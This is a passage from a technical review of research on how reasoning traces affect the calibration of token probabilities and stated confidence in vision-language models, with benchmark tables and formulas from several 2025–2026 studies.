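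One of their examples doesn't fit the mechanism neatly. The question was which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, was a symptom, but then chose it anyway. That was the right answer, and the model gave it a probability about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning. In another example, the model reasoned coherently but mistakenly and gave the wrong option a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% in typical cases of correct reasoning. Probabilities after reasoning can evidently keep some useful information, but two hand-picked examples can't show how much.

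### Early commitment, and models that escape the collapse

If reasoning mostly reinforces an early answer, the model's final answer should already be the most probable option near the start of the trace. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of each option after every reasoning step in 18 models. The final answer was often the most probable option before reasoning began or within the first few steps. When that answer was wrong, its probability stayed high or rose, while the probability of the correct option declined.

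Reasoning can still improve answers. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured its net gain, which is how often it corrected an initially wrong answer minus how often it overturned a right one. Reasoning-trained models had larger net gains than ordinary models, and on mathematical problems with diagrams their accuracy kept improving as they used more of the trace. For those models, some of the growth in confidence reflects progress on the problem. In the Qwen3-VL reasoning models, however, the gains were largest when the text contained most of the information and shrank when all of it was in the picture.

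Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, suppressed reasoning in five models trained by reinforcement learning to produce it. They supplied a short, uninformative thinking block so that each model would go straight to its answer. Answer entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain, rose for every model on all four datasets for which they report it. Video-R1's entropy went from 0.044 to 3.73 on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations, while its accuracy barely changed (94.6% and 93.9%). ViGoRL-Spatial became less certain on another benchmark even though its accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.8%.

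These results support the idea that the trace sharpens the answer distribution without a matching gain in accuracy. They are weaker evidence of how much it sharpens the distribution, because a prewritten thinking block is unusual input for a model trained to reason, and unfamiliar text may raise entropy on its own. One of the five models, SpaceR, had an entropy above 10 in both conditions, equivalent to well over a thousand equally likely tokens. Its figures deserve little weight because such high entropy is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of about 97% on WhatsUp.

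Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, found a larger collapse in one reasoning model but not in another. The study asked models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph and measured how well answer entropy separated false "yes" answers from true ones. The AUROC was 0.899 for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.492, no better than chance, for the reasoning-trained version. But GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from another developer, scored 0.716 even though it also reasoned before nearly every answer. Singal concludes that the collapse depends on how developers train the model.

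The Qwen reasoning model gave only 34 false "yes" answers and GLM only 35, so each figure for these two could be off by roughly 0.1. The gap between the two Qwen models is much larger than that, but its cause is unclear. Singal attributes it to the thinking mode, though the two models also differ in training. The reasoning-trained one also did not give a clear "yes" or "no" on 22% of the questions, so the scores cover different sets of answers. GLM's score of 0.716 rules out a complete collapse, but a partial one remains possible because there is no figure for GLM without reasoning.

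Task difficulty also seems to matter. On HallusionBench, the harder benchmark of charts and illusions, answer entropy in the Qwen reasoning model recovered to 0.662. Singal also measured the average entropy of the tokens in the trace, which outperformed answer entropy on the object questions for both Qwen (0.647) and GLM (0.759). This is consistent with reasoning moving uncertainty from the answer into the trace.

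### Which kind of confidence the case covers

Welch and colleagues did not find the same inflation in self-check probability. Across their datasets, reasoning raised it for some answers and lowered it for others. Its ranking quality also sometimes improved and sometimes worsened.

| Dataset | Self-check, direct | Self-check, prompted reasoning | Self-check, reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet photographs | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
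| OK-VQA | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 |
| MathVista | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |

Across the 16 comparisons with prompted reasoning, the self-check's PRR rose in six and fell in ten. Its ECE improved in all eight comparisons on the exam and mathematics questions and worsened in all four on OK-VQA. With the reasoning-trained model, the self-check's ranking got worse on every dataset. These mixed results don't rule out harm from reasoning, but a uniform rise in confidence can't explain them.

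This comparison is complicated by a difference in the prompts. In the reasoning condition, the model also had to explain why it was or wasn't confident in its answer before replying "yes" or "no" to the self-check. If that explanation leans towards approval, implicit answer conditioning could also apply to the "yes". The extra reasoning could instead help the model detect a mistake. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

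Welch and colleagues did not ask models to state their confidence, and it cannot be inferred from token probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gave models questions without images and recorded both their stated confidence and their token probabilities. The models later chose between giving their answer to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know". In the four models that did not reason, calibrated token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher on a scale with ten labelled levels. Token probabilities showed no consistent gap between the two. The pattern for stated confidence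 also held in four reasoning models.

Welch and colleagues' argument could be extended. If a reasoning trace strengthens commitment, and stated confidence reflects commitment, then reasoning might also raise stated confidence. But the two kinds of commitment may have little in common. The first is the influence of the preceding text on the next word, and the second is a later decision about whether to show an answer to a user. Kumaran did not test whether the first leads to the second, and used no images.

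Welch and colleagues also did not vary the quality or ambiguity of the images. Implicit answer conditioning could raise confidence most when the image is poor, because a model that would directly give its best guess a probability of 0.3 has more room to rise than one that would give it 0.9. However, direct answers to poor images often have high token probabilities already, as they did for the darkened food photographs, which would leave little room for reasoning to raise them. Testing this would require the same images at several levels of degradation, with and without reasoning.

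### Agreement as a remedy

Welch and colleagues recommend agreement between repeated samples as the practical alternative. The formula for averaging over traces explains why this might work. Ten samples contain ten different traces, so if reasoning can lead the model to either "beagle" or "basset hound", some replies will give one answer and some the other. Reasoning improved the ECE of agreement in all 16 comparisons, and it improved the ranking for every model on three of the four datasets.

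| Dataset | Agreement, direct | Agreement, prompted reasoning | Agreement, reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet photographs | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

The pet photographs are the exception. The PRR of agreement fell there in all four prompted models, although by rank correlation, a second measure in the paper, agreement got worse in two and better in two. This is a problem for the recommendation, because naming a breed depends mainly on what the model sees, while the datasets where agreement did best involve more calculation or knowledge. On the pet photographs, the self-check had a higher PRR than agreement in four of the five models that reasoned, and it needs far fewer samples. Qwen3-VL-8B did better on these photographs without reasoning. Its direct answers were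 more accurate, and their token entropy had a PRR of 0.735.

Part of the improvement elsewhere comes from a low starting point. On the exam questions, agreement was nearly uninformative for direct answers, and reasoning brought it to 0.434, slightly below what token entropy achieved without reasoning. MathVista was the only benchmark where agreement after prompted reasoning clearly beat every signal available from a direct answer.

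A deeper problem, identified by Huy and colleagues, is that repeated sampling does not change the image, so all ten traces can start from the same misreading. Ordinary repeated sampling did comparatively well in their tests on MMVet, a benchmark they describe as testing mainly reasoning. Comparing the traces' answers can reveal uncertainty between arguments, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake that every argument shares.

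Repeated wrong answers are not rare. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified images from CIFAR, a set of very small photographs. It gave the same answer at least ten times for 4,058 of them. A separate confidence method caught wrong answers for 304 of those images, or 7.5%, and may have missed others.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out when a majority can mislead. Suppose the right answer gets 20% of the samples. If the other 80% all go to one wrong answer, agreement is 0.8 and the majority is wrong. If they are spread evenly over four wrong answers, none gets more than 20%. In general, let $P(a^*)$ be the probability of the right answer and $\beta$ that of the most popular wrong one. If

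$$\beta \leq \frac{1 - P(a^*)}{L},$$

then the most likely answer must be correct whenever its probability exceeds $1/L$. A large $L$ means that the errors are scattered. On the charts they tested, the median $L$ among wrong majorities was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 0.67 to 0.75. Half of the wrong majorities were more concentrated than that and would need a higher one. At $L = 1$, where all the errors coincide, no level of agreement is safe.

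A chart's appearance can be varied without changing its meaning, since a program can draw the same data in many styles. Agreement among answers across eight drawings separated right from wrong answers better than agreement across eight samples from one drawing, with an AUROC 0.102 higher on average. The test covered only three older open models and synthetic charts, and did not compare answers with and without reasoning. Still, it suggests that users worried about visual mistakes should vary the image as well as the reasoning trace. A blurred photograph can't be redrawn from its data, so any variation, including added noise, risks changing the evidence.

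The computation needed to measure agreement between samples also limits its use. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 1,373 tokens before each MathVista answer, so ten samples take nearly 14,000 tokens to check an answer that is usually one or two tokens long. Welch and colleagues note that the samples can run in parallel and that fewer than ten still give a usable signal.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that training a model to agree with itself, which would take fewer resources, can make agreement useless as a signal of correctness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers, without correct labels, and repeated the experiment five times. On types of chart not seen in training, agreement rose every time, while accuracy on single drawings fell by 8 to 19 percentage points.

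## The view that reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate

Reasoning can make answer-token probability less reliable and still improve stated confidence, because the two signals are only loosely related. The main evidence from models that read images comes from Xuan and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason, was much better calibrated than models without that training. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in text-only models and tested more directly whether reasoning causes them.

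### Ten models on image questions

In their main comparison, Xuan and colleagues tested ten models on five benchmarks: exam questions with images (MMMU-Pro), questions about educational videos (VideoMMMU), factual questions about pictures (Visual SimpleQA), and math problems with figures (MathVista and MathVision). They told every model to reason step by step and then give an answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%.

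Five of the ten models, including GPT-4.1, had no special training in reasoning. Three, including o1, reason mainly in text. The other two, o3 and o4-mini, also use images when they reason, typically by cropping and enlarging part of the picture. The table shows MMMU-Pro results for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text and images | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.800 |
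| o4-mini | Text and images | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.790 |
| o1 | Mainly text | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.700 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | Mainly text | 55.2% | 0.312 | 0.705 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | Mainly text | 45.2% | 0.433 | 0.638 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | None | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.658 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | None | 38.7% | 0.492 | 0.560 |

o3 had the lowest ECE of the ten models on every benchmark except Visual SimpleQA, where o4-mini's was slightly lower. In two repeat runs on MMMU-Pro, o3's ECE was 0.042 and 0.059, so random variation in sampling doesn't explain the result. o3 and o4-mini also did better on AUROC.

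The mathematical benchmarks are less convincing. The models were about equally accurate only on MathVista, although Xuan and colleagues stress that calibration differed on both benchmarks despite similar accuracy. Accuracy on MathVision ranged from 24.9% to 56.0%. On MathVista, all ten models scored between 42% and 50%, which is suspicious. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL came within five points of o3, whereas the similarly small Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.6% in Welch and colleagues' tests. If the scoring marked many right answers as wrong, every model would look overconfident and every AUROC would move towards chance. On MathVista, o3 had half the ECE of GPT-4.1 (0.242 against 0.485) but a lower AUROC (0.586 against 0.632).

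### The same content as a picture and as text

Xuan and colleagues also used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents each problem in two formats. A mathematical function appears as a plot or a formula, a network as a drawing or a table of connections, and a chess position as a picture of the board or a list of moves. The problem is the same in both, so a difference in calibration must come from the format.

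Most models were much worse calibrated with pictures than with text. In the mathematics tasks, Qwen2.5-VL 72B was right 99.1% of the time with formulas and 60.3% with plots, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.008 to 0.353. Across all tasks, the ECE of o1 rose from 0.109 with text to 0.265 with pictures. The ECE of o3 fell from 0.081 to 0.037, even though its accuracy also fell, from 89.7% to 79.5%.

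o3's results with formulas complicate the explanation. It was right 99.3% of the time but had an ECE of 0.075, and nearly all of this error must be underconfidence because a model that is almost always right has almost no room to be overconfident. Its low ECE on harder pictures may therefore come partly from a general tendency to state lower confidence, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. This can't be the full explanation, since lower confidence alone would not give o3 its high AUROC on MMMU-Pro.

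### Lower confidence or higher accuracy?

ECE can improve because a model states less confidence or because it gets more answers right. Xuan and colleagues' tables do not include average confidence, but accuracy and ECE together put a limit on it. Overconfidence is the weighted average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, with positive and negative gaps cancelling out. ECE averages the same gaps without their signs, so overconfidence can't exceed it:

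$$\overline{\text{conf}} - \overline{\text{acc}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \leq \text{ECE}.$$

Average confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus ECE. It reaches that limit when no bin is underconfident.

The two Kimi-VL models are the study's closest match, because they come from the same family and have the same size. On MMMU-Pro, the upper limit on average stated confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE, is 0.452 + 0.433 = 0.885 for the reasoning-trained version and 0.387 + 0.492 = 0.879 for the ordinary one. The reasoning-trained model's better ECE may therefore reflect its higher accuracy, with no reduction in stated confidence. Its ECE was worse than the ordinary version's on Visual SimpleQA (0.476 versus 0.421) and on the IsoBench pictures (0.462 versus 0.411).

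The published accuracy and ECE imply that o3's average stated confidence on MMMU-Pro was at most 0.784, compared with limits of 0.949 for o1 and 0.971 for GPT-4.1. The true averages could be lower. However, Xuan and colleagues' calibration curves for MathVision show that o1 and several other models were overconfident across much of the range, which suggests that their averages were close to their limits. So o3 probably stated less certainty than most of the other models.

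The study can't show that reasoning was the cause. Every model reasoned before answering, so the study doesn't compare reasoning with answering directly. No version of o3 without the reasoning training is public, and o3 may differ from GPT-4.1 in many other ways. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain o3's advantage because OpenAI has not published enough about how the model works.

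Calibration also depends on how models report their confidence. When the models gave it in words instead of numbers, the expected calibration error of o4-mini rose from 0.174 to 0.275, while that of Skywork-R1V2, which reasons mainly in text, fell from 0.312 to 0.232. This made o4-mini, which thinks with images, the worse calibrated of the two.

Finally, these benchmarks are hard but not visually ambiguous. Each question has a right answer, and the pictures are generally clear enough to support it. A low ECE on exam questions doesn't show whether o3 would lower its confidence for a photograph too dark to read.

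### Does a closer look explain the difference?

Xuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning with images makes confidence more reliable. This is plausible because an enlarged crop could reveal a detail that contradicts the model's first impression, but the crop can only help if it affects the answer. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in six open models, partly by replacing the crop the model requested with a same-shaped one from elsewhere in the picture.

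In three of the models, Wang and colleagues also measured the gap between the probability of the right option and that of its strongest rival before and after each request. On V*, a benchmark of fine visual details, DeepEyes's gap grew by an average of 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with the irrelevant one, so most of the increase had little to do with what the crop showed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the real crop added 0.200 and the irrelevant one 0.001, so that model did use the new evidence. They did not test o3 or measure stated confidence, but their results show that the ability to zoom in doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence depends on what it sees.

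The type of tool may also matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that access to web search made AI agents more overconfident, while access to a code interpreter made them less so. It attributes the difference to the noise in search results and the definite feedback from running a program. An enlarged crop of a blurred photograph gives no such feedback, because it contains no more information than the original.

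### Stronger evidence from text-only models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning-trained models with ordinary models built on the same four 32-billion-parameter models. They used two general-knowledge question sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, on which reasoning makes little difference to accuracy, and two harder multiple-choice sets. Every model had to reason to an answer, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

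In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning-trained models did better on every measure in the main results. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The full results contain one more exception, on mathematical questions from MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its ordinary counterpart (0.105 against 0.094).

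Higher accuracy can't explain these calibration gains as easily as it can for Kimi-VL. On NonambigQA, four of the six reasoning-trained models were less accurate than their counterparts, yet all six had a lower ECE. R1-Distill-Qwen was right 49.1% of the time with an ECE of 0.195, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 was right 51.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.297. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most 0.686 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.814 for Qwen2.5. This upper limit was lower for the reasoning-trained model in all six comparisons, which suggests that these models stated lower confidence.

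Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison because users can switch its reasoning mode on or off without changing the model. Yoon and colleagues' main tables contain identical figures for Qwen3 in reasoning mode and for another model, QwQ, which looks like a copying error. But they also ran a version in which models chose a verbal label without a probability attached, and they report separate figures for Qwen3 there. In that version, Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.169 to 0.079 with reasoning on, and its AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.778.

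The size of the benefit depends on how models are asked to state their confidence. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of a choice from ten levels, the reasoning-trained model had a higher ECE than its counterpart in three of four pairs on NonambigQA, although the difference for Qwen3 was only 0.001. AUROC still improved in all four pairs. Xuan and colleagues asked for a plain percentage, the format in which reasoning helped ECE least in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

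### How confidence changes during the trace

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut off each reasoning trace at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level each time. Calibration generally improved steadily as the trace progressed in the reasoning-trained models. The ordinary models mostly showed no clear trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

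In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen had to name the Athenian reformer who set up the Council of 500. It gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again once it had ruled him out.

They then edited this model's traces to find out which parts mattered. GPT-4.1 removed expressions of doubt such as "maybe" from one version. From another, it removed everything that did not directly support the final answer, including alternatives and changes of mind. Both edited versions also lacked the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence, so the second row of the table is the fairest baseline.

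| Trace (TriviaQA) | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Also without expressions of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Also without alternatives and changes of mind | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

When the trace argued only for the final answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as it was with no trace. This fits well with Welch and colleagues' account, in which reasoning that points to one answer makes that answer look certain. Stated confidence seems to become more accurate when the reasoning also includes evidence against the answer. Removing expressions of doubt made the model more overconfident, but its confidence ranked the answers better, because it mostly used two levels and the higher one was usually right.

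The model may have responded to the tone of the text as much as to the quality of the argument. The experiment can't separate the two, because a passage about a rival answer usually also sounds less certain. In vision-language models, Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence often changes little when they replace the reasoning trace.

Ordinary models also benefited from this style of reasoning when Yoon and colleagues showed them three example traces from R1-Distill-Qwen before each question. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy increased by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that the reasoning itself matters, not only the training.

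Yoon and colleagues made a model reason for longer by adding "Wait," to the end of its finished trace, but its Brier score did not consistently improve. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the quantity, though other studies disagree about the effect of length.

None of these experiments used images, and the same behaviours may help less with them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that the behaviours that reasoning-trained models display more often on image questions are not the ones most strongly associated with correct answers. Another limitation is that R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated confidence below 55%, which would be far too high for images on which a model is right a quarter of the time.

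### Newer models

The models in Xuan and colleagues' main comparison are now old, but their appendix adds GPT-5. It was more accurate than o3 on MMMU-Pro (76.6%) but had about twice the ECE (0.099 to 0.109 over three runs). Its AUROC was similar to o3's. Calibration apparently doesn't always improve as reasoning models become more capable.

The closest 2026 counterpart is *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026), which tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was given a grid of similar dogs, baskets or tangrams (abstract figures made of geometric pieces) and had to find the one a person had described. In some conditions the first description was deliberately vague or missing, and the model could ask questions. The ambiguity therefore came from the description rather than the quality of the image.

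Stated confidence was usually higher than accuracy, especially when the first description was vague or missing. Wang and Rambow also varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and its smaller version on the tangrams. When GPT-5.4 received a full description and could ask questions, its accuracy rose from 52.4% without reasoning to 60.7% with medium effort and 61.3% with high effort. Calibration improved modestly and, like accuracy, levelled off after medium effort.

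This supports the view that reasoning helps, but the cause may again be higher accuracy. Across Wang and Rambow's main experiments, ECE had a rank correlation of −0.96 with accuracy, so it added little information beyond accuracy. They also counted how often a model changed its choice after learning more. GPT-5.4 did so six times without correcting a mistake, and its confidence rose by an average of 11.2 percentage points.

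Text-only results for closed models are more encouraging. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 with high effort. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, so recent models are not all overconfident. But five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than a model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

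### Asking about the picture first

If models overlook their uncertainty about an image, asking about it separately might help. Xuan and colleagues tested a two-stage prompt that they call visual confidence-aware prompting. The model first describes the picture in detail and states its confidence in the description. It then solves the problem, taking both into account, and states its confidence in the answer. The table compares this method with an ordinary step-by-step prompt on the IsoBench pictures.

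| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, two-stage | ECE, ordinary | ECE, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 47.7% | 49.2% | 0.467 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.7% | 57.0% | 0.431 | 0.365 |
| InternVL3 78B | 54.1% | 56.0% | 0.412 | 0.331 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 53.8% | 53.8% | 0.364 | 0.315 |
| o4-mini | 78.1% | 77.4% | 0.110 | 0.095 |

All five models became better calibrated, but the four open ones were still badly overconfident. Higher accuracy could explain about half of the improvement in Qwen2.5-VL 72B, but none of the improvement in Skywork-R1V2, whose accuracy did not change. For o4-mini, asking the model to review its finished answer worked slightly better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.089.

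The method helped more when more of the problem was in the image. On exam questions with a single image, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-VL 72B by 0.024 when the question was in text and by 0.041 when the question was printed inside the image. Xuan and colleagues think that writing a description exposes uncertainty about what the image shows. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adding another round to refine the description removed most of the benefit and raised ECE back to 0.455.

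Misreading the picture explains only part of the model's calibration error. When Xuan and colleagues gave the same small model a correct, human-written description along with the picture, its accuracy rose to 65.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.298. They did not test the method on blurred or darkened images. It could work there only if the model's confidence in its description fell as the image got worse.

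*VL-Calibration* (2026) takes the idea further by training a model to state its visual confidence $c_{\text{vis}}$ and its reasoning confidence $c_{\text{reas}}$ separately. The final confidence is their harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\, c_{\text{vis}}\, c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}.$$

A visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give a combined confidence of 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average. High reasoning confidence therefore can't fully make up for low visual confidence.

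## The view that stated confidence hardly depends on the reasoning

Both views so far assume that the reasoning trace shapes a model's confidence, by either inflating or correcting it. Yang and colleagues argue that in the vision-language models they tested, stated confidence hardly depends on the trace. Some of those models had been trained to improve their stated confidence, so it matters what that training rewards.

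### Training confidence to follow the image

In Xiao, Xu and Gan's *VL-Calibration*, a model states its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence separately, and the harmonic mean of the two becomes its confidence in the answer. The visual score is the model's confidence in a description of the picture that it writes before reasoning. Training with the harmonic mean gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.098, compared with 0.145 for an ordinary average.

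Let $\Phi$ be the combined confidence, and let $z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for a reply is

$$R = z - 2(\Phi - z)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - s)^2.$$

The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a Brier penalty, which is smallest on average when confidence equals the chance of being right. If a model gets 45% of one type of question right, its best policy is to state a confidence of 0.45 on each one. The third term pulls the visual score $c_{\text{vis}}$ towards $s$, an estimate of how certain the model's perception was.

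Xiao, Xu and Gan have no labels for whether each description is correct, so they build $s$ from

$$S = \log D_{\text{KL}} - \log H.$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities of the description's words change when the software hides 80% of the image, and $H$ is the average entropy of those words. $S$ is high when the description depends on the image and the model had little uncertainty about the wording. The software then standardises $S$ within each training batch and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The resulting target therefore reflects how a description compares with others in its batch, not the probability that it is correct. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions, $S$ separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, so the training signal is useful but noisy.

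Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the training cut Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763. Accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7%. Because the original model was overconfident almost everywhere, the 21-point gain in accuracy would have produced about two thirds of the drop in ECE even if the model's confidence had not changed.

RLCR, an earlier method that trains a single confidence score with a Brier penalty, is a fairer baseline. It reached 70.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.167. Splitting the score in two lowered the ECE only slightly by itself, to 0.164. Adding the visual target lowered it to 0.121, and a heavier penalty on visually uncertain words in wrong answers lowered it to 0.098.

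Xiao, Xu and Gan also removed the pictures from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. The table shows average stated confidence.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

This is good evidence that training can make stated confidence depend on whether there is a picture. But a missing picture is an easier case than a dark or blurred one, and 0.218 is still high for a problem whose picture is missing.

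Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, train directly on damaged images, pairing 1,936 pictures with copies that have noise in the regions an image encoder attends to most. They measure confidence from token probabilities, not from what the model states. At each position in the response, they average the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens, then average over the whole response. This score is higher when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have very low probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 score 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 score 0.80.

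For a set of competition mathematics problems, the table shows how far this score moved from its value on the original image, before and after Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained. In one example, a score of 15.2 counts as low confidence and 17.3 as high.

| Damage | Change before training | Change after training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 0.662 | 0.638 |
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 | 0.662 | 0.651 |
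| Changed viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 0.650 | 0.642 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 0.654 | 0.631 |

Before training, two kinds of damage made the model slightly more confident. Afterwards, all four lowered its confidence clearly, but its ECE barely changed.

The two terms of the reward may explain this. One grows with the gap in confidence between the clean and the noisy image, even when the noisy image still supports the answer. The other adds the model's confidence $C$ when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time, the expected value of this second term is $0.6C - 0.4C = 0.2C$, which is highest at full confidence. A Brier penalty would have favoured a confidence of 0.6. Du and colleagues' training therefore makes confidence sensitive to the image but provides little incentive for it to match the model's accuracy.

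### Replacing parts of the trace

Neither method checks whether confidence depends on the reasoning. A model could reduce its Brier penalty by learning how often it gets each type of question right, without using its own reasoning trace. Yang and colleagues tested for this dependence in three ways, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B and the VL-Calibration model built from it.

In the first test, they divided each trace into a visual description, a chain of reasoning and a final answer. They replaced one part with alternatives and kept the others fixed. They then compared the model's probabilities for the confidence scores 0 to 10 under different versions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

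$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The researchers treat anything up to 0.1 as little change. For example, if the probability of stating 9 falls from 90% to 60%, with the remainder on 8 in both cases, the divergence is 0.09. The table shows the share of swaps that made little difference, as a range across four mathematical benchmarks.

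| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The reasoning clearly affected stated confidence more than the description did. In the base model, about four in five reasoning swaps changed the confidence distribution by more than the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that confidence hardly depends on the reasoning.

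The visual result is also weaker than it looks, because the swaps only reworded the model's description of the picture. Yang and colleagues asked another model to describe the picture differently while staying consistent with the image and keeping the same answer. A model whose confidence depends on its description should be about equally confident after two accurate versions, so a small change in confidence doesn't show that the description had no effect.

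Swapping the answer is more revealing, because confidence is supposed to be about the answer. In most cases, a different candidate answer hardly changed the base model's stated confidence. Yang and colleagues note that Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), in *ADVICE*, had already found this in text-only models.

### Hiding the trace

In the second test, Yang and colleagues hid part or all of the trace while the model produced its confidence score. The words stayed in place, but later tokens couldn't attend to them. Confidence fell modestly as the hidden share rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, but went back up when the whole trace was hidden.

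They take this as a sign that the models make no meaningful use of the trace, because a model that did should become less confident as more of the trace is removed. But a trace missing three quarters of its words is also strange input, unlike a question followed directly by an answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) shows this problem in a model that decides when to intervene. Cutting its reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. The original first half did bring decisions closer to those the model made with its full reasoning, so the content had some influence too. Yang and colleagues did not include a comparable filler condition, so part of the dip at 75% may come from the broken format.

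The rebound was also incomplete in the base models, whose confidence was still 0.04 to 0.08 lower without a reasoning trace than with one. The VL-Calibration models were the only ones whose average confidence was slightly higher without a trace.

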